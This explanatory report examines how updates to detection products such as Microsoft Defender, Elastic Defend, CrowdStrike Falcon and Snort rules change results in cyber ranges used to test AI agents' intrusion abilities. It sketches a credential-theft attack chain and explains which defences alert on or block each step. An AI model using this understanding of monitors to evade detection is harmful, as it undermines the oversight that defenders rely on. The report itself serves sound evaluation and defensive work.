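# Signature updates and product version drift in cyber ranges that test AI intrusion

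## Why product updates can change a cyber range result

A cyber range is an isolated test network of real or virtual machines in which people run attacks and measure how far the attacks get. Ghanem (2025) noted in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that training people is probably the largest market for cyber ranges. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds them to test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. It places an AI agent (a language model that can run commands and read their output) on one machine in the network, gives it a goal such as control of an administrator's account, and lets it work without human help. A run is one attempt by one agent, from a clean start to its end. A campaign is all the runs in one period, usually to test one or a few models.

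Earlier tests mostly used capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent has to find a hidden string on a vulnerable server. A program can grade these by comparing strings, but Ghanem said they rarely include features such as Windows machines, networks in which some machines cannot reach others, and defensive monitoring. He said he would probably first want to check whether an agent can avoid setting off a monitoring system. To test this, a range's operators have to install detection products, which raise alerts on suspicious activity or block it. Vendors change these products constantly, so two models that attack the same range months apart may face different defences, which may explain part of the difference between their scores.

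### One intrusion and four detection products

A hypothetical company network has a workstation, a file server and a domain controller, the Windows server that holds the accounts and password data for the whole network. The agent starts on a Linux machine with a network connection and no password.

The agent begins by scanning, which means sending short connection requests to many addresses to learn which machines exist. A network intrusion detection system compares this traffic with its rules, and a rule that counts connection attempts per source will raise an alert once the count passes some limit, perhaps within seconds. If the system receives only a copy of the traffic, it can only raise alerts. If the operators have placed it in the path of the traffic, it can also drop the packets, which leaves the agent with an incomplete map of the network.

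The agent then breaks into a weak service on the workstation and copies over a tool that extracts passwords. Antivirus software scans the file when it is written to disk or when Windows tries to start it. The software compares the file with signatures (descriptions of known malicious files) and often also checks it with a machine-learning model. If the scan flags the file, the antivirus normally quarantines it and raises an alert at the same moment; otherwise, the tool runs.

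Once the tool is running, it reads the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that holds logged-in users' credentials. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software records what programs do on each machine, and an unfamiliar program opening LSASS memory is a well-known sign of credential theft. Depending on its settings, the EDR product raises an alert, blocks the access, kills the program or cuts the workstation off from the network.

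The agent logs on to the file server with an administrator's password. From there it asks the domain controller for everyone's password hashes, using the same request that domain controllers send each other. Windows allows an administrator to do both, and the only unusual thing is that the request comes from a file server, which has no reason to make it. Windows logs these events, and a log-analysis system collects the logs from all machines and checks them against its rules, either continuously or every few minutes. The alert may well come after the domain controller has sent the hashes. The log-analysis system also doesn't block anything unless the operators have connected it to an automatic response.

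Commercial products mix these four roles. For example, according to Hutter's student thesis, *Automated Testing Framework for Malware Detection* (2025), Microsoft Defender for Endpoint combines antivirus scanning, behaviour analysis and threat intelligence from the cloud.

### What can change inside a product

Product state means everything that determines how a product reacts at a given moment. Its parts change by different routes and at different speeds. For each part, the table gives one change that would alter the outcome of the password theft on the workstation.

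| Part of the product state | What it is | A change that would alter the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Program | The installed software as a whole, including the sensor that records events | The new sensor records a kind of memory access that the old one missed |
| Engine | The program code that applies detection content to files, events or traffic | The new engine can unpack the tool's compressed file, so an old signature now matches |
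| Detection content | Signatures, rules, machine-learning models and exception lists | The vendor adds a signature for the tool, or withdraws a rule that caused false alarms |
| Settings | Which functions are on, and whether a rule blocks or only logs | The rule that protects LSASS moves from logging to blocking |
| Cloud service | The vendor's servers, which the product asks for a verdict | The local signatures do not match, but the server now classes the file as malicious |
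| Stored history | Alerts, risk scores and learned behaviour from earlier runs | The workstation still carries a high risk score, and the product isolates it at the next alert |

Drift is a change in any of these between runs that someone means to compare. Operators choose the settings and can often delay a new program version, but they cannot control changes to the cloud service. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) ran repeated attacks on an eight-machine network protected by Microsoft Defender XDR, a commercial product that includes EDR. They switched off its cloud-delivered protection because Microsoft changes the detection intelligence behind it independently of the experiment. Both work for Horizon3.ai, whose automated penetration-testing product, NodeZero, they used as the attacker. That commercial interest is a reason for caution about how seldom Defender stopped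 NodeZero, but less so about how much Defender's behaviour varied between attacks.

### The outcomes that an update can move

The most common measure is the number of steps completed. AISI's range "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's model completed an average of 22 steps over ten attempts and reached the end in three of them. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

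Detection products add three more outcomes. The simplest is the number of alerts raised, though this depends on how a product reports as well as what it detects. Prinos and Brush point out that Defender's event table shows certain rule matches only once per hour for each process, so a vendor could alter the count by changing that limit without changing what the product detects.

Time to first alert is the time from the agent's first action to the first alert the agent caused. Establishing that the agent caused an alert takes work. In the same experiments, the rule for detecting credential theft from LSASS fired 55 times, mostly on ordinary Windows system processes rather than the attacker's tools. If a run ends without such an alert, the tester knows only that the time to first alert exceeds the length of the run.

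The share of undetected runs is the fraction of all runs in which the agent triggered no alert. An agent that gives up after five minutes can also go undetected, so this share means little without the number of steps the agent completed.

An update can change some of these outcomes without affecting others. If a vendor adds a rule that logs activity but doesn't block it, the first alert may come earlier and the share of activity that goes undetected may fall, while the agent completes the same steps as before.

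### Alerts and blocks

An alert affects the agent only if a person or an automatic response acts on it. Otherwise, the agent's commands return the same output, and it continues as it would have without the alert. AISI's April 2026 ranges did not even penalize actions that would set off alerts.

A block changes the rest of the run. The agent may find that its file is gone, its command returns an error, or its account no longer works. It may then try another tool, look for a different route, retry the failed command repeatedly, or stop. That choice affects which machines it reaches, which alerts it triggers, and how much it uses of its token budget, the amount of text it may read and write in a run. On a chain of 32 steps, a new block at step 5 with no way around it limits the score to 4, even if the agent could have completed all the later steps.

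Prinos and Brush saw an extreme form of this in their early trials. Alerts left over from previous attacks pushed machines into a high risk class, and Defender's automatic response then contained user accounts, isolated machines and stopped credential theft and movement between machines. Several attacks in a row produced almost no data. Logging and blocking are therefore not fully separate, because alerts that stop nothing when they appear can add up and trigger a block in a later run.

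A change to blocking damages a comparison more than a change to alerting does. If an update adds a log-only rule, the tester can still compare the number of steps the agent completed with earlier results, provided that nothing responds to the extra alerts. A new blocking rule puts every outcome in doubt, because the agent may never reach the part of the network where the tester would have taken the other measurements.

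### The comparison problem

Y(model, product state) is the average outcome a model would reach over many runs against products in one state. The outcome can be any of those above. For example, a tester might run model A in spring, when the products are in state 1, and model B in autumn, when the products are in state 2.

| | Product state 1 | Product state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | Y(A,1), measured | Y(A,2), unknown |
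| Model B | Y(B,1), unknown | Y(B,2), measured |

The obvious figure to report is Y(B,2) − Y(A,1), and it mixes the change of model with the change of defence. One can separate the two on paper:

Y(B,2) − Y(A,1) = [Y(B,2) − Y(A,2)] + [Y(A,2) − Y(A,1)]

The left bracket compares the two models against the same defences, which is what the tester wants to know. The right bracket is the effect of drift on model A. Both contain Y(A,2), which nobody has measured, so the tester cannot calculate either bracket from the two campaigns alone.

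Drift can hide an improvement from one model to the next. Suppose models A and B both favour the same public password-stealing tool, and the vendor adds a signature for it over the summer, after model A is tested. Model B is better at every step after the theft, but many of its runs now fail at the theft itself, so it gets the same score that model A got in spring and the tester reports no progress. Drift can also make a model look better than it is. If the vendor withdraws a rule because customers complained of false alarms, model B succeeds with the same technique that was blocked when model A used it, and the result looks like a new skill in evasion.

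Nor does drift have to affect both models equally. A signature for a public tool costs a model a great deal if it knows no other way, and costs almost nothing to a model that writes its own tools. The equation could just as well use the other unknown cell:

Y(B,2) − Y(A,1) = [Y(B,1) − Y(A,1)] + [Y(B,2) − Y(B,1)]

Here the bracket for drift describes drift's effect on model B, which will usually differ from its effect on model A. A tester therefore cannot correct for drift by subtracting the same amount from every model's score.

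Chance also affects the result, because an average over a few runs only approximates Y. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for the earlier version. That range had no detection products, so the improvement could be due to a better model or to luck. In a defended range, it could also be due to a product update between the two tests.

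AISI already fixes some test conditions so that results stay comparable over time. For example, it limits its shorter cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens each, and accepts that this cap understates what the models can do. The same reasoning supports fixing the product state, but that is harder than fixing a token cap because an outside company can change its product overnight.

### From undefended to defended ranges

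Until recently, AISI's published range results did not raise this problem. In April 2026 AISI wrote that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tooling, so it could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. It planned ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response, partly because ranges without defences would soon be too easy to tell the strongest models apart. In May it still described its ranges as "small, undefended enterprise networks" and again announced plans to add active defences. By then the newer version of Mythos Preview had completed both ranges.

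Other groups had begun to add defences. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, compared an AI attacker on the same infrastructure with and without an AI defender. The attacker took over every machine when alone, but its success fell to between 0 and 55% against the defender. This shows that the defence can matter as much as the model, although a defender that reconfigures the network is a much bigger change than a week of new signatures. Prinos and Brush studied a case closer to ordinary drift. With the same Defender configuration, they counted about nine times as many automatic blocks in one baseline attack as in another two days earlier. They attributed this to the product's own changing behaviour, but they introduced a full clean-up of old alerts only later in the series, so stored history may account for some of the rise.

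AISI's first result from a hardened range came on 1 December 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route to the goal. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the range ran automated endpoint protection but had no security team and no human or AI incident response. Nobody acted on alerts, so the endpoint protection could have affected the outcome only by blocking actions automatically. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National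 Cyber Security Centre therefore warned that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team.

Zorz cautions that the Windows patches dated from before September 2026 and that AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it worked badly with the range's nested virtual machines. Zorz's caveats don't include the name of the endpoint product or the date of its signatures. Both would matter to anyone comparing a later model with these. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* dates the GPT-6.2 Astra tests to 10–13 November. Signatures as old as the patches would have been more than two months out of date by then.

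Long runs also give a product more time to change. GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted 42.6 hours, and a product that fetches new content every few hours would change many times in that period. Mathur quotes AISI as saying that all the evaluations ran with the internet off. If that applied to the whole range, and not only to the agent's machine, it would have prevented direct downloads and cut the endpoint product off from any cloud service.

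Drift is unlikely to explain the gap between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol, because it would have to have turned a defence that stopped every run into one that stopped none. A router error also let the models reach internal services from their starting machine, and AISI intends to correct it in the next version of the range. Closer results will be harder to interpret. If one model solves five of twelve runs and its successor solves eight, a change in what the endpoint product blocks could account for the whole difference.

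## How much detection content changes over time

Whether an update could explain a difference of a few runs depends on how often detection content changes and how often those changes alter what the product detects. Researchers have measured how often content changes by reading the revision histories of published rules. They have approximated how often the changes alter detection by giving the same traffic or files to products with newer content.

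### How often rules change

*Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (Long and Evans, 2026) tracks 6,859 rules for log-analysis systems up to 10 April 2026. Of these, 4,204 come from Sigma, a community project whose first rules date from December 2016. The other 2,655 come from Splunk Security Content, a collection that the software company Splunk writes for its log-analysis product and opened to the public in December 2018.

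Most revisions in these collections don't affect detection, because they only correct a description or change the layout of the output. To separate them from revisions that do, Long and Evans translated the Sigma rules into Splunk's search language and discarded the parts of each rule that only group or format events the rule has already matched. They wrote the remaining condition as a tree. Each leaf is one test, such as "the process name equals powershell.exe", and the branches join the tests with AND, OR or NOT. They then merged nested groups of the same type and put the tests in a fixed order, so that "A and (B and C)" and "C and B and A" produce the same tree.

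If two versions of a rule produce the same tree, they match the same events and the revision is cosmetic. If the trees differ, a second procedure pairs the parts that appear in both, and the unpaired parts are what changed. For example, one Sigma rule for encoded PowerShell commands grew from 13 nodes to 15, and the procedure identified the two added nodes, which narrowed one of the rule's alternatives.

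Only 12,902 of the 146,566 revisions, about 9%, changed the logic of a rule. Those changes nevertheless reached more than half of all rules.

| | Sigma | Splunk Security Content |
|---|---|---|
| Rules with at least one change of logic, as a share of all rules | 56.0% | 56.2% |
| Median number of logic changes per changed rule | 2 | 2 |
| Median time from creation to the first change, among changed rules | 61 days | 147 days |
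| Changed within 90 days of creation, as a share of changed rules | 54.2% | 42.9% |
| Changed within 90 days of creation, as a share of all rules (calculated) | about 30% | about 24% |

The last row is the product of the first and fourth (for Sigma, 0.560 × 0.542 ≈ 0.30). The 54.2% covers only rules that changed at some point, so reading it as the share of all new rules that change within three months would nearly double the true figure. The 30% may be slightly low, because some rules were less than 90 days old when Long and Evans took their copy. A tester who loads brand-new Sigma rules can expect about three in ten of them to have different logic three months later.

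Older rules change too. Among rules with at least three years of history, 30.1% in Sigma and 31.6% in Splunk's collection had a logic change more than two years after they were created.

The 56% includes some edits that don't affect detection, because two rules can have different trees and still match the same events. Most of the largest edits rewrote a long chain of ORs as a single list. But the method leaves out changes to how a rule groups events after matching them, which can also affect whether an alert appears.

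*Ruling the Rules* (Vermeer, Van Eeten and Gañán, 2022) found much less editing in rules for network intrusion detection. The study covered about 130,000 rules at a managed security provider, a company that monitors other organisations' networks. The provider wrote one rule set itself and bought two from the vendor Emerging Threats, one for each of the open-source detection systems Snort and Suricata. It bought a fourth from Talos, the group that maintains the official Snort rules.

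All four sets grew. The provider's own set grew from 20 rules in 2008 to 2,065. The commercial sets grew by 11% to 29% over the two to three years for which the provider had kept copies, and the largest reached 53,000 rules. Deletions were rare except when Emerging Threats occasionally purged its sets. Many of the rules it deleted listed servers that attackers no longer used.

Only about 23% of the rules changed in what they detect while they were in use. In the Talos set, 97% of rules stayed in use without a meaningful update. The short histories of the commercial sets may explain part of the gap between the 23% and Long and Evans's 56%, since a rule with two years of history has had less time to change than one with nine. The kind of rule probably matters too, because many Emerging Threats rules match a single known malicious address or domain, which leaves little to refine. Drift in network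 products is therefore likely to come more from added rules than from rewritten ones.

### Wider and narrower rules

An update can make a product more or less sensitive. Long and Evans asked GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, to classify the reason for each edit by comparing consecutive versions of a rule. In Sigma, 41.3% of the logic changes widened coverage and 30.2% reduced false alarms. In Splunk's collection the figures were 35.9% and 18.0%, but GPT-5 could not determine the reason for another third. About 30% of Sigma's changed rules and 26% of Splunk's had moved in both directions at different times, or roughly one in six or seven of all rules. The labels are based only on the text of the rules. Long and Evans checked them for consistency but had no alerts from real networks to compare them with.

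One of their examples is a Splunk rule that raises an alert when certain Windows system programs start PowerShell, a command shell, because attackers who move from one machine to another often run commands this way. The late 2021 version covered every case in which the parent program was svchost.exe, which hosts Windows services. The early 2026 version leaves out svchost.exe when it hosts the task scheduler, since that is usually harmless. In a range, an agent that used a scheduled task to start PowerShell on a second machine would have matched the old rule but would probably not match the new one, so it would look stealthier without having changed its technique.

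Vermeer and colleagues read a random sample of 50 updates from each of their four sets. In the Talos sample, 30% made a rule more specific, 24% made it more general, and 30% fixed bugs. In the provider's own set, 36% made a rule more specific and only 10% made it more general. All 100 sampled Emerging Threats updates added new threat intelligence, such as a changed malicious address.

Some edits last only a few days. Long and Evans found that 9.2% of Sigma's changed rules and 25.4% of Splunk's had a revision that altered the tree and that the next revision reversed. The median time to reversal was about five days in Sigma and about a week in Splunk. Many of these edits were harmless experiments with notation, but a few were mistakes. In July 2024, a stray word accidentally added a condition to a Splunk rule about the creation of access keys for Amazon's cloud. The next revision removed it.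 An operator who copied the collection between those two revisions and kept that copy for a whole campaign would have used the faulty rule throughout.

### The same traffic with newer rules

Asad, Adhikari and Gashi (2023) came closest to testing drift directly in *A perspective–retrospective analysis of diversity in signature-based open-source network intrusion detection systems*. They ran Snort and Suricata on two public recordings of network traffic containing known attacks, one from 6 July 2017 and the other from 22 and 23 February 2018, using about 70 sets of rules dated between 2017 and 2020. They kept both program versions fixed, so any difference in the results came from the rules and the lists of malicious addresses supplied with them.

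The recordings came with labels that mark each flow, or network conversation, as malicious or benign, so Asad and colleagues could calculate sensitivity (the share of malicious flows that the system flagged) and specificity (the share of benign flows that it left alone). On the 2017 recording, Snort's sensitivity fell by more than 5% from the 2017 rules to the 2018 rules and by less than 1% the year after. It then rose by more than 19% with the 2020 rules, while specificity fell by 1.6%. Someone who repeated a 2017 test in 2018 would have found the same attack harder to detect.

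In their rule-by-rule analysis, Asad and colleagues link the 2020 rise to a rule that first appeared that year and fired thousands of times. It raises an alert when Snort has not seen a connection's opening handshake, which can also happen in harmless traffic. In their later discussion, they instead credit changes in the lists of malicious addresses. On either account, a handful of rules changed the overall result, and better knowledge of the attacks had little to do with the rise. Only five of the Snort rules that fired on this recording varied in how often they fired from year to year, while 13 fired the same number of times under every year's rules.

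On the 2017 recording, rule updates changed Suricata's alerts much more than its sensitivity. Sensitivity never rose by more than 0.69% from one year to the next, but only seven rules fired equally often with the rules of all four years. On the 2018 recording, seven rules that Emerging Threats had added by 2019 produced many alerts that the same traffic had not raised before. Some of these rules cover probes for EternalBlue, an attack on Windows file sharing. In a range that reports the number of alerts, such an update would make the attacker look much noisier, even if the product flagged nearly the same share of malicious activity.

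With the 2017 recording, Snort's sensitivity was practically constant within each year's rules and changed only between years. Each year's rule files spanned four weeks to three and a half months, and the gaps between one year's files and the next were six to ten months. Sensitivity would therefore have differed between two campaigns a year apart, but not between two campaigns a few weeks apart. This pattern comes from one product and one recording, which is too little evidence to treat three months as a safe interval.

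Asad and colleagues' findings are also limited because they used the default settings, chose rule files partly by what was available, and had only two recordings with a narrow range of attacks. Recorded traffic cannot change in response to a block, so the study measures changes in alerts but gives little evidence of how far an attacker would have got.

### The same files with newer antivirus engines

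VirusTotal is an online service that scans files with engines from more than 70 security vendors. For *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020) selected 14,423 Windows program files that users had first submitted on 31 August 2018. They had VirusTotal rescan the files every day for 13 months and collected the verdicts of 65 engines. On the first day, about half of the files were flagged by at least one engine.

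The shares reported for different causes imply about 2.6 million verdict changes, or a little under three for each combination of file and engine. More than half of the changes reversed the next day. On one day, CrowdStrike's engine switched its verdict on 3,739 files, about a quarter of the files studied, and then switched back. If a tester had compared two models in short campaigns and one campaign had fallen on such a day, the tester could easily have mistaken the result for a difference between the models.

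Engine updates caused most of the changes. In about 15% of cases, however, the engine gave two different verdicts on the same file even though its version number and update date had not changed. Zhu and colleagues could not explain these cases. Holding the engine at one version would not have prevented them, so repeated runs against an apparently identical product may still differ.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how many files had settled, meaning that no engine changed its verdict again before the study ended. Only 9.37% of the files had settled by day 50. This figure is a poor guide to drift in an ordinary range, which usually runs one or two products, because a change by any of the 65 engines made a file count as unsettled. When they left out the 15 engines with the most changes, 43.19% of the files were stable from the first day. With only the five steadiest engines, 88.05% were. How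 much a range's antivirus verdicts drift will depend heavily on which product the operators choose.

The same caution applies to *Maat* (2020), which covers a shorter period. Between 12 and 26 April 2019, only 15% of the Android apps in one collection kept the same verdicts from all of VirusTotal's scanners. Just over half had at least two verdict changes.

The number of scanners that flag an app can also stay the same while individual scanners change their verdicts. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) compares VirusTotal's reports from 27 September and 8 November 2019 on ten malicious apps. For three of the apps, the number of scanners that flagged them did not change, but in one of these cases a scanner called Zillya had started to flag the app and another called Trustlook had stopped. For an agent that used this app, a range would have become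 harder if it ran Zillya and easier if it ran Trustlook.

On average, detection of new malware improves over time. In *Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making*, Haq, Abhishta and colleagues (2024) collected VirusTotal results every day for 90 days on 1,500 malware files uploaded to a public exchange in November 2023. An average of about 64% of scanners flagged each file on the first day. This rose to almost 69% after 30 days and then stayed about the same. If an agent uses a tool published last week, a campaign a month later will probably face somewhat better detection. For a tool that has been public for years, most of this improvement has probably already happened, although any single engine's verdict can still change.

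VirusTotal's engines differ from the desktop versions of the same products, so these rates don't apply directly to products in a range. The rates also cover only verdicts from file scans, and an EDR product may still stop a program that passes the scan.

### From changed rules to changed results

None of these studies measured drift using AI intrusion runs. Prinos and Brush repeated whole intrusions against Defender, but for only nine days and with an automated penetration-testing product. For longer periods, one has to infer changes in run results from changes in rules and verdicts, and that inference can fail for several reasons.

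The provider that Vermeer and colleagues studied recorded more than 62 million alerts from its customers' networks between 2009 and 2018. About 85% of the rules never produced an alert, and 672 rules, or 0.5% of the total, produced 80% of the alerts. A single AI agent in a small range will probably do fewer kinds of things than all the attackers on hundreds of real networks, so an even smaller share of the rules should apply to its actions. A weekly update with hundreds of new rules may easily contain none that are relevant to the agent.

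This is especially likely for rules that match known malicious addresses and domains. Machines in a closed range have private addresses, and the agent cannot contact a criminal's server on the internet, so these rules have almost nothing to match. The Emerging Threats sets had the most updates in Vermeer and colleagues' data, but the updates in their sample were of this general kind and would seldom affect a closed range.

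The rules an AI agent is likely to trigger may also change more than the rest. Among the provider's own rules, those that had raised alerts without leading to an investigation averaged 0.97 changes to their detection conditions, compared with 0.25 for those that had never raised an alert. Analysts notice a rule when it produces too many alerts, and then they narrow it. Across all four sets the difference was small (0.18 against 0.16), perhaps because the commercial vendors did not see this provider's alerts. An EDR vendor that collects alerts from its customers may behave more like the provider. Its edits would then be concentrated on common techniques, which are the ones an AI agent is most likely to try.

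Even a low rate of change per rule can add up over a run. Sigma had 8,234 logic changes in about nine years, an average of about 220 every 90 days, which is between 5 and 6% of the number of rules now active. Editing has fallen sharply since 2022, so this example assumes that only 3% of rules change between two campaigns. If an agent's usual route through the network involves 20 rules, the chance that at least one of them has changed is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. This calculation also assumes that edits are independent, which they often aren't. Emerging Threats, for example, rewrote nearly 4,000 similar rules in one wave. When edits come in bulk, many intervals between campaigns will have no relevant changes and a few will have many.

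Such a change may not alter the result. If three rules cover the theft of a password and the vendor withdraws one, the agent still triggers an alert. The time to first alert can also stay the same if an earlier action has already triggered one. The share of undetected runs is more likely to change when only one rule covers everything the agent does, because a single edit can raise it from 0% to 100%.

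The number of steps an attacker completes depends on what the defenses block. Sigma and Splunk rules only raise alerts, so even a large change in them normally doesn't affect that number. But a single changed antivirus verdict on a file can end an attack that depends on it. The antivirus measurements are therefore more worrying for a range that reports completed steps.

Detection can change even for tools that an agent writes itself. Zhu and colleagues made 120 new variants of known ransomware by disguising the code, and the engines' verdicts on them changed over time in much the same way as on the main collection. Some vendors scan VirusTotal submissions on their own servers, so they may have received copies of the variants and learned from them. But vendors never receive a tool that an agent writes inside a closed range, so its detection can change only through updates they made for other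 reasons.

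## List what each detection product updates

A detection product usually has several components, each with its own version number and delivery method. An operator who records only "Elastic Defend 8.16.5" has identified the program but not the malware models, rules and exception lists it loads, which may have changed that morning. The operator needs to list everything that can change before trying to freeze any of it.

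### How to make the inventory

1. List every detection product on every machine, including any that came with the operating system. Products on the same machine can interfere with each other. In version 8.16.2 of its software, Elastic reworked part of a Windows driver because a conflict with another vendor's product, CrowdStrike Falcon, could crash the machine.
2. Divide each product into the components that update separately. A component usually has its own version number, download address or update setting, and the vendor's release notes and settings pages are the best places to look for these.
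3. For each component, note how often it changes, where the update comes from, which version number (if any) changes with it, and who decides when it arrives.
4. Test the list. Leave a spare copy of each machine connected for about five weeks, which is long enough to include a monthly release, and record version numbers and file hashes every day. If a content file changes and no number on the list changes with it, the list is missing something.

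With most commercial products, the vendor decides when an update is ready, and the operator can influence only how soon a machine installs it, for example by choosing a slower release channel. The inventory should record the vendor's release schedule and the operator's update settings. It should also be dated, because vendors change their schedules and how they deliver updates.

### Elastic Defend

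Elastic Defend is an EDR product that also scans files for malware. Elastic calls its detection content "protection artifacts". In the forum thread *How often does Elastic Defend integration auto update signatures*, a respondent writing for Elastic gave the usual release schedule. New machine-learning models for Windows and macOS program files come out once a month, and new behaviour rules twice a month. Lists of harmless files that the models wrongly flag come out on most days from Monday to Thursday. YARA rules (text patterns that identify malicious files), ransomware protection, general exceptions and event filters have no fixed schedule. The respondent said Elastic may release any of these more or less often as needed.

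This adds up to about 20 content releases a month, nearly all of them exception lists. Two campaigns run a month apart will therefore almost never face the same content, although a new exception for a harmless file seldom matters to an attacker. By default, each machine checks for new content every hour and installs it automatically. An operator can instead pin the content to a chosen date, as Elastic's *Configure updates for protection artifacts* explains.

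Event filters can affect other products in the range. Elastic maintains a default set of filters that stop the program from sending routine system events to the log store. If a new filter removes an event that a log-analysis rule depends on, that rule will stop firing even though nobody has edited it.

The Elastic Defend program on each machine changes only when someone upgrades Elastic Agent, the software that manages the machine. The server-side parts have version numbers too, which are easy to mistake for the program's version. A respondent in *Elastic Defend backward compatibility* explained that upgrading the Elastic Defend "integration" changes only components on the server, so the server may show 8.14 while every protected machine still runs 8.13.

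New program versions can change detection without any new rules. In one release, Elastic doubled the default file size limit for malware scans from 75 to 150 MiB, so the product would scan a 100 MiB attack tool only after that upgrade. Another release fixed false behaviour alerts that appeared when the operating system reused a process ID, so an upgrade can also lower the alert count.

The rules Elastic supplies for its log-analysis system are a separate component on the server. Until Elastic fixed the fault in versions 8.17.6, 8.18.1 and 9.0.1, adding an Elastic Defend integration upgraded all the installed rules to their latest versions and deleted any exceptions users had added. An operator who added the integration for a new group of machines mid-campaign could have accidentally changed the log rules for the entire range.

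The operator can identify the installed artifacts by the manifest version, a number that rises with each artifact release. Each machine reports this number in the `Endpoint.policy.applied.artifacts.global.version` field of its policy-response records, according to Elastic's *Configure offline endpoints and air-gapped environments*. Elastic publishes different artifact files for each program version, so the inventory should list both the program version and the manifest version.

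On 24 February 2025, Elastic released manifest 1.0.1381 to mitigate a fault that could crash Elastic Defend on Windows when it raised several ransomware alerts. Machines with an internet connection received the mitigation automatically, without a change in program version. Program version 8.16.6 fixed the fault itself. Closed networks that hosted their own artifacts got the mitigation only when their operators copied it over.

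Elastic Defend 8.16.5 could therefore have behaved differently in two ranges when an agent started encrypting files. It would have raised its alerts and kept running in the connected range, but might have crashed in the closed one and missed some of the agent's next actions. A tester who compared only program versions would have had no reason to suspect the product.

### Microsoft Defender

On Windows, Microsoft Defender has four components with separate version numbers: the platform (the antivirus program), the engine, the detection content (which Microsoft calls "security intelligence") and the EDR sensor (MsSense.exe). For April 2026, Microsoft lists platform 4.18.26040.7, engine 1.1.26040.8 and security intelligence 1.451.6.0. The "2604" in the platform and engine versions stands for the year and month.

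Microsoft's *Use safe deployment practices to safeguard and manage your environment* distinguishes monthly software and driver updates from updates to security intelligence and detection logic, which can arrive several times a day. Microsoft writes that it uses the frequent updates to "constantly tweak detection logic", so besides adding signatures for new malware, they can change how Defender treats an old, well-known technique.

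Microsoft includes a new engine in a security intelligence update once a month and delivers the platform separately, as package KB4052623. An operator who blocks the platform package but allows "only signatures" will therefore still receive new engines. Microsoft still offers separate channel settings for the platform, the engine and security intelligence, which is another reason to give each its own row in the inventory.

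Microsoft used to include the EDR sensor in the monthly Windows security update, so the Windows patch level indicated which sensor a machine had. In a notice dated 5 June, Microsoft (2026) announced that sensor updates would instead arrive through Microsoft Update, as package KB5005292. The change began with Windows 10 in late May, and Microsoft expected to complete it for Windows 10 and 11 by autumn. After the change, two machines with the same Windows patches may have different sensors. The new updates also rarely require a restart, so a sensor could change during a run without an obvious interruption.

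Ranges that mix operating systems need a separate entry for each one. Microsoft's April 2026 Defender release for Linux came with engine 1.1.26010.1004, apparently from January judging by its number, while the Windows release for the same month had an April engine. New machines can also differ, because a Windows installation image contains whatever version of Defender its maker included. Microsoft publishes a package that updates the platform, engine and security intelligence in these images. Without it, a machine that the operator rebuilds between campaigns may start with much older defences than the other machines in the range.

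### CrowdStrike Falcon

CrowdStrike's EDR product, Falcon, runs a program called a sensor on each machine. Detection content reaches the sensor by two routes. One type, Sensor Content, arrives only with a new sensor version. CrowdStrike (2024) explained that customers can install the newest version (N) or stay one or two versions behind (N-1 or N-2).

According to Mount Holyoke College's *Understand Crowdstrike Falcon Sensor updates*, the default is N-1, one release behind the latest, which usually keeps a machine's sensor not much more than 30 days old. This suggests CrowdStrike releases a new sensor every few weeks. Customers can also get early builds three to five days before general release, or join a long-term track that changes only in June and December.

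Rapid Response Content comes separately, in channel files. In 2024, a customer who chose an older sensor still received new Rapid Response Content, and on 19 July one of these updates crashed Windows machines around the world.

CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) describes how an update crashed Windows. The update extended a detection capability that CrowdStrike had first released in February. It supplied 21 input fields, but the sensor expected 20, so the sensor read beyond the memory that held its inputs.

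The full root-cause report, which SecurityWeek quotes, traces the crash to a fault that was in the sensor program before 19 July and was exposed by new content. CrowdStrike's software for checking new content assumed a different number of inputs from the number the sensor supplied, and the company had no test that would have caught the mismatch. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of Windows sensors were online by 29 July, compared with the week before the update.

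A range running Falcon could have lost its Windows machines that day with no change to its recorded sensor version. An AI agent would have completed fewer steps because the machines were offline, even if Falcon had detected nothing. Most content updates have much smaller effects, but they reach the sensor the same way and also leave its version unchanged.

After the outage, CrowdStrike (2024) promised to release content in stages and to let customers choose when and where it arrived. Its current settings divide content into four categories: sensor operations, system critical, vulnerability management and rapid response. For each category, the operator can choose early access or general release and add a delay in hours. In an example policy for critical systems, CrowdStrike delays them by 72, 48, 24 and 0 hours respectively. A delay only postpones an update, so content can still change during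 a long campaign.

CrowdStrike describes the "rapid response" category as content for allow and block lists, which seems narrower than what the company called Rapid Response Content in 2024. An operator who delays only that category may leave other detection content on its normal schedule, so the inventory should list all four categories.

### Suricata and Snort

Most operators load the Suricata and Snort engines with rules from outside suppliers. The engine changes when someone installs a new version, though a scheduled job may do this on a Linux machine with automatic package updates. Rules change much more often, and new ones arrive daily. Uber processes more than 90,000 rules and sends them to its network sensors several times a day.

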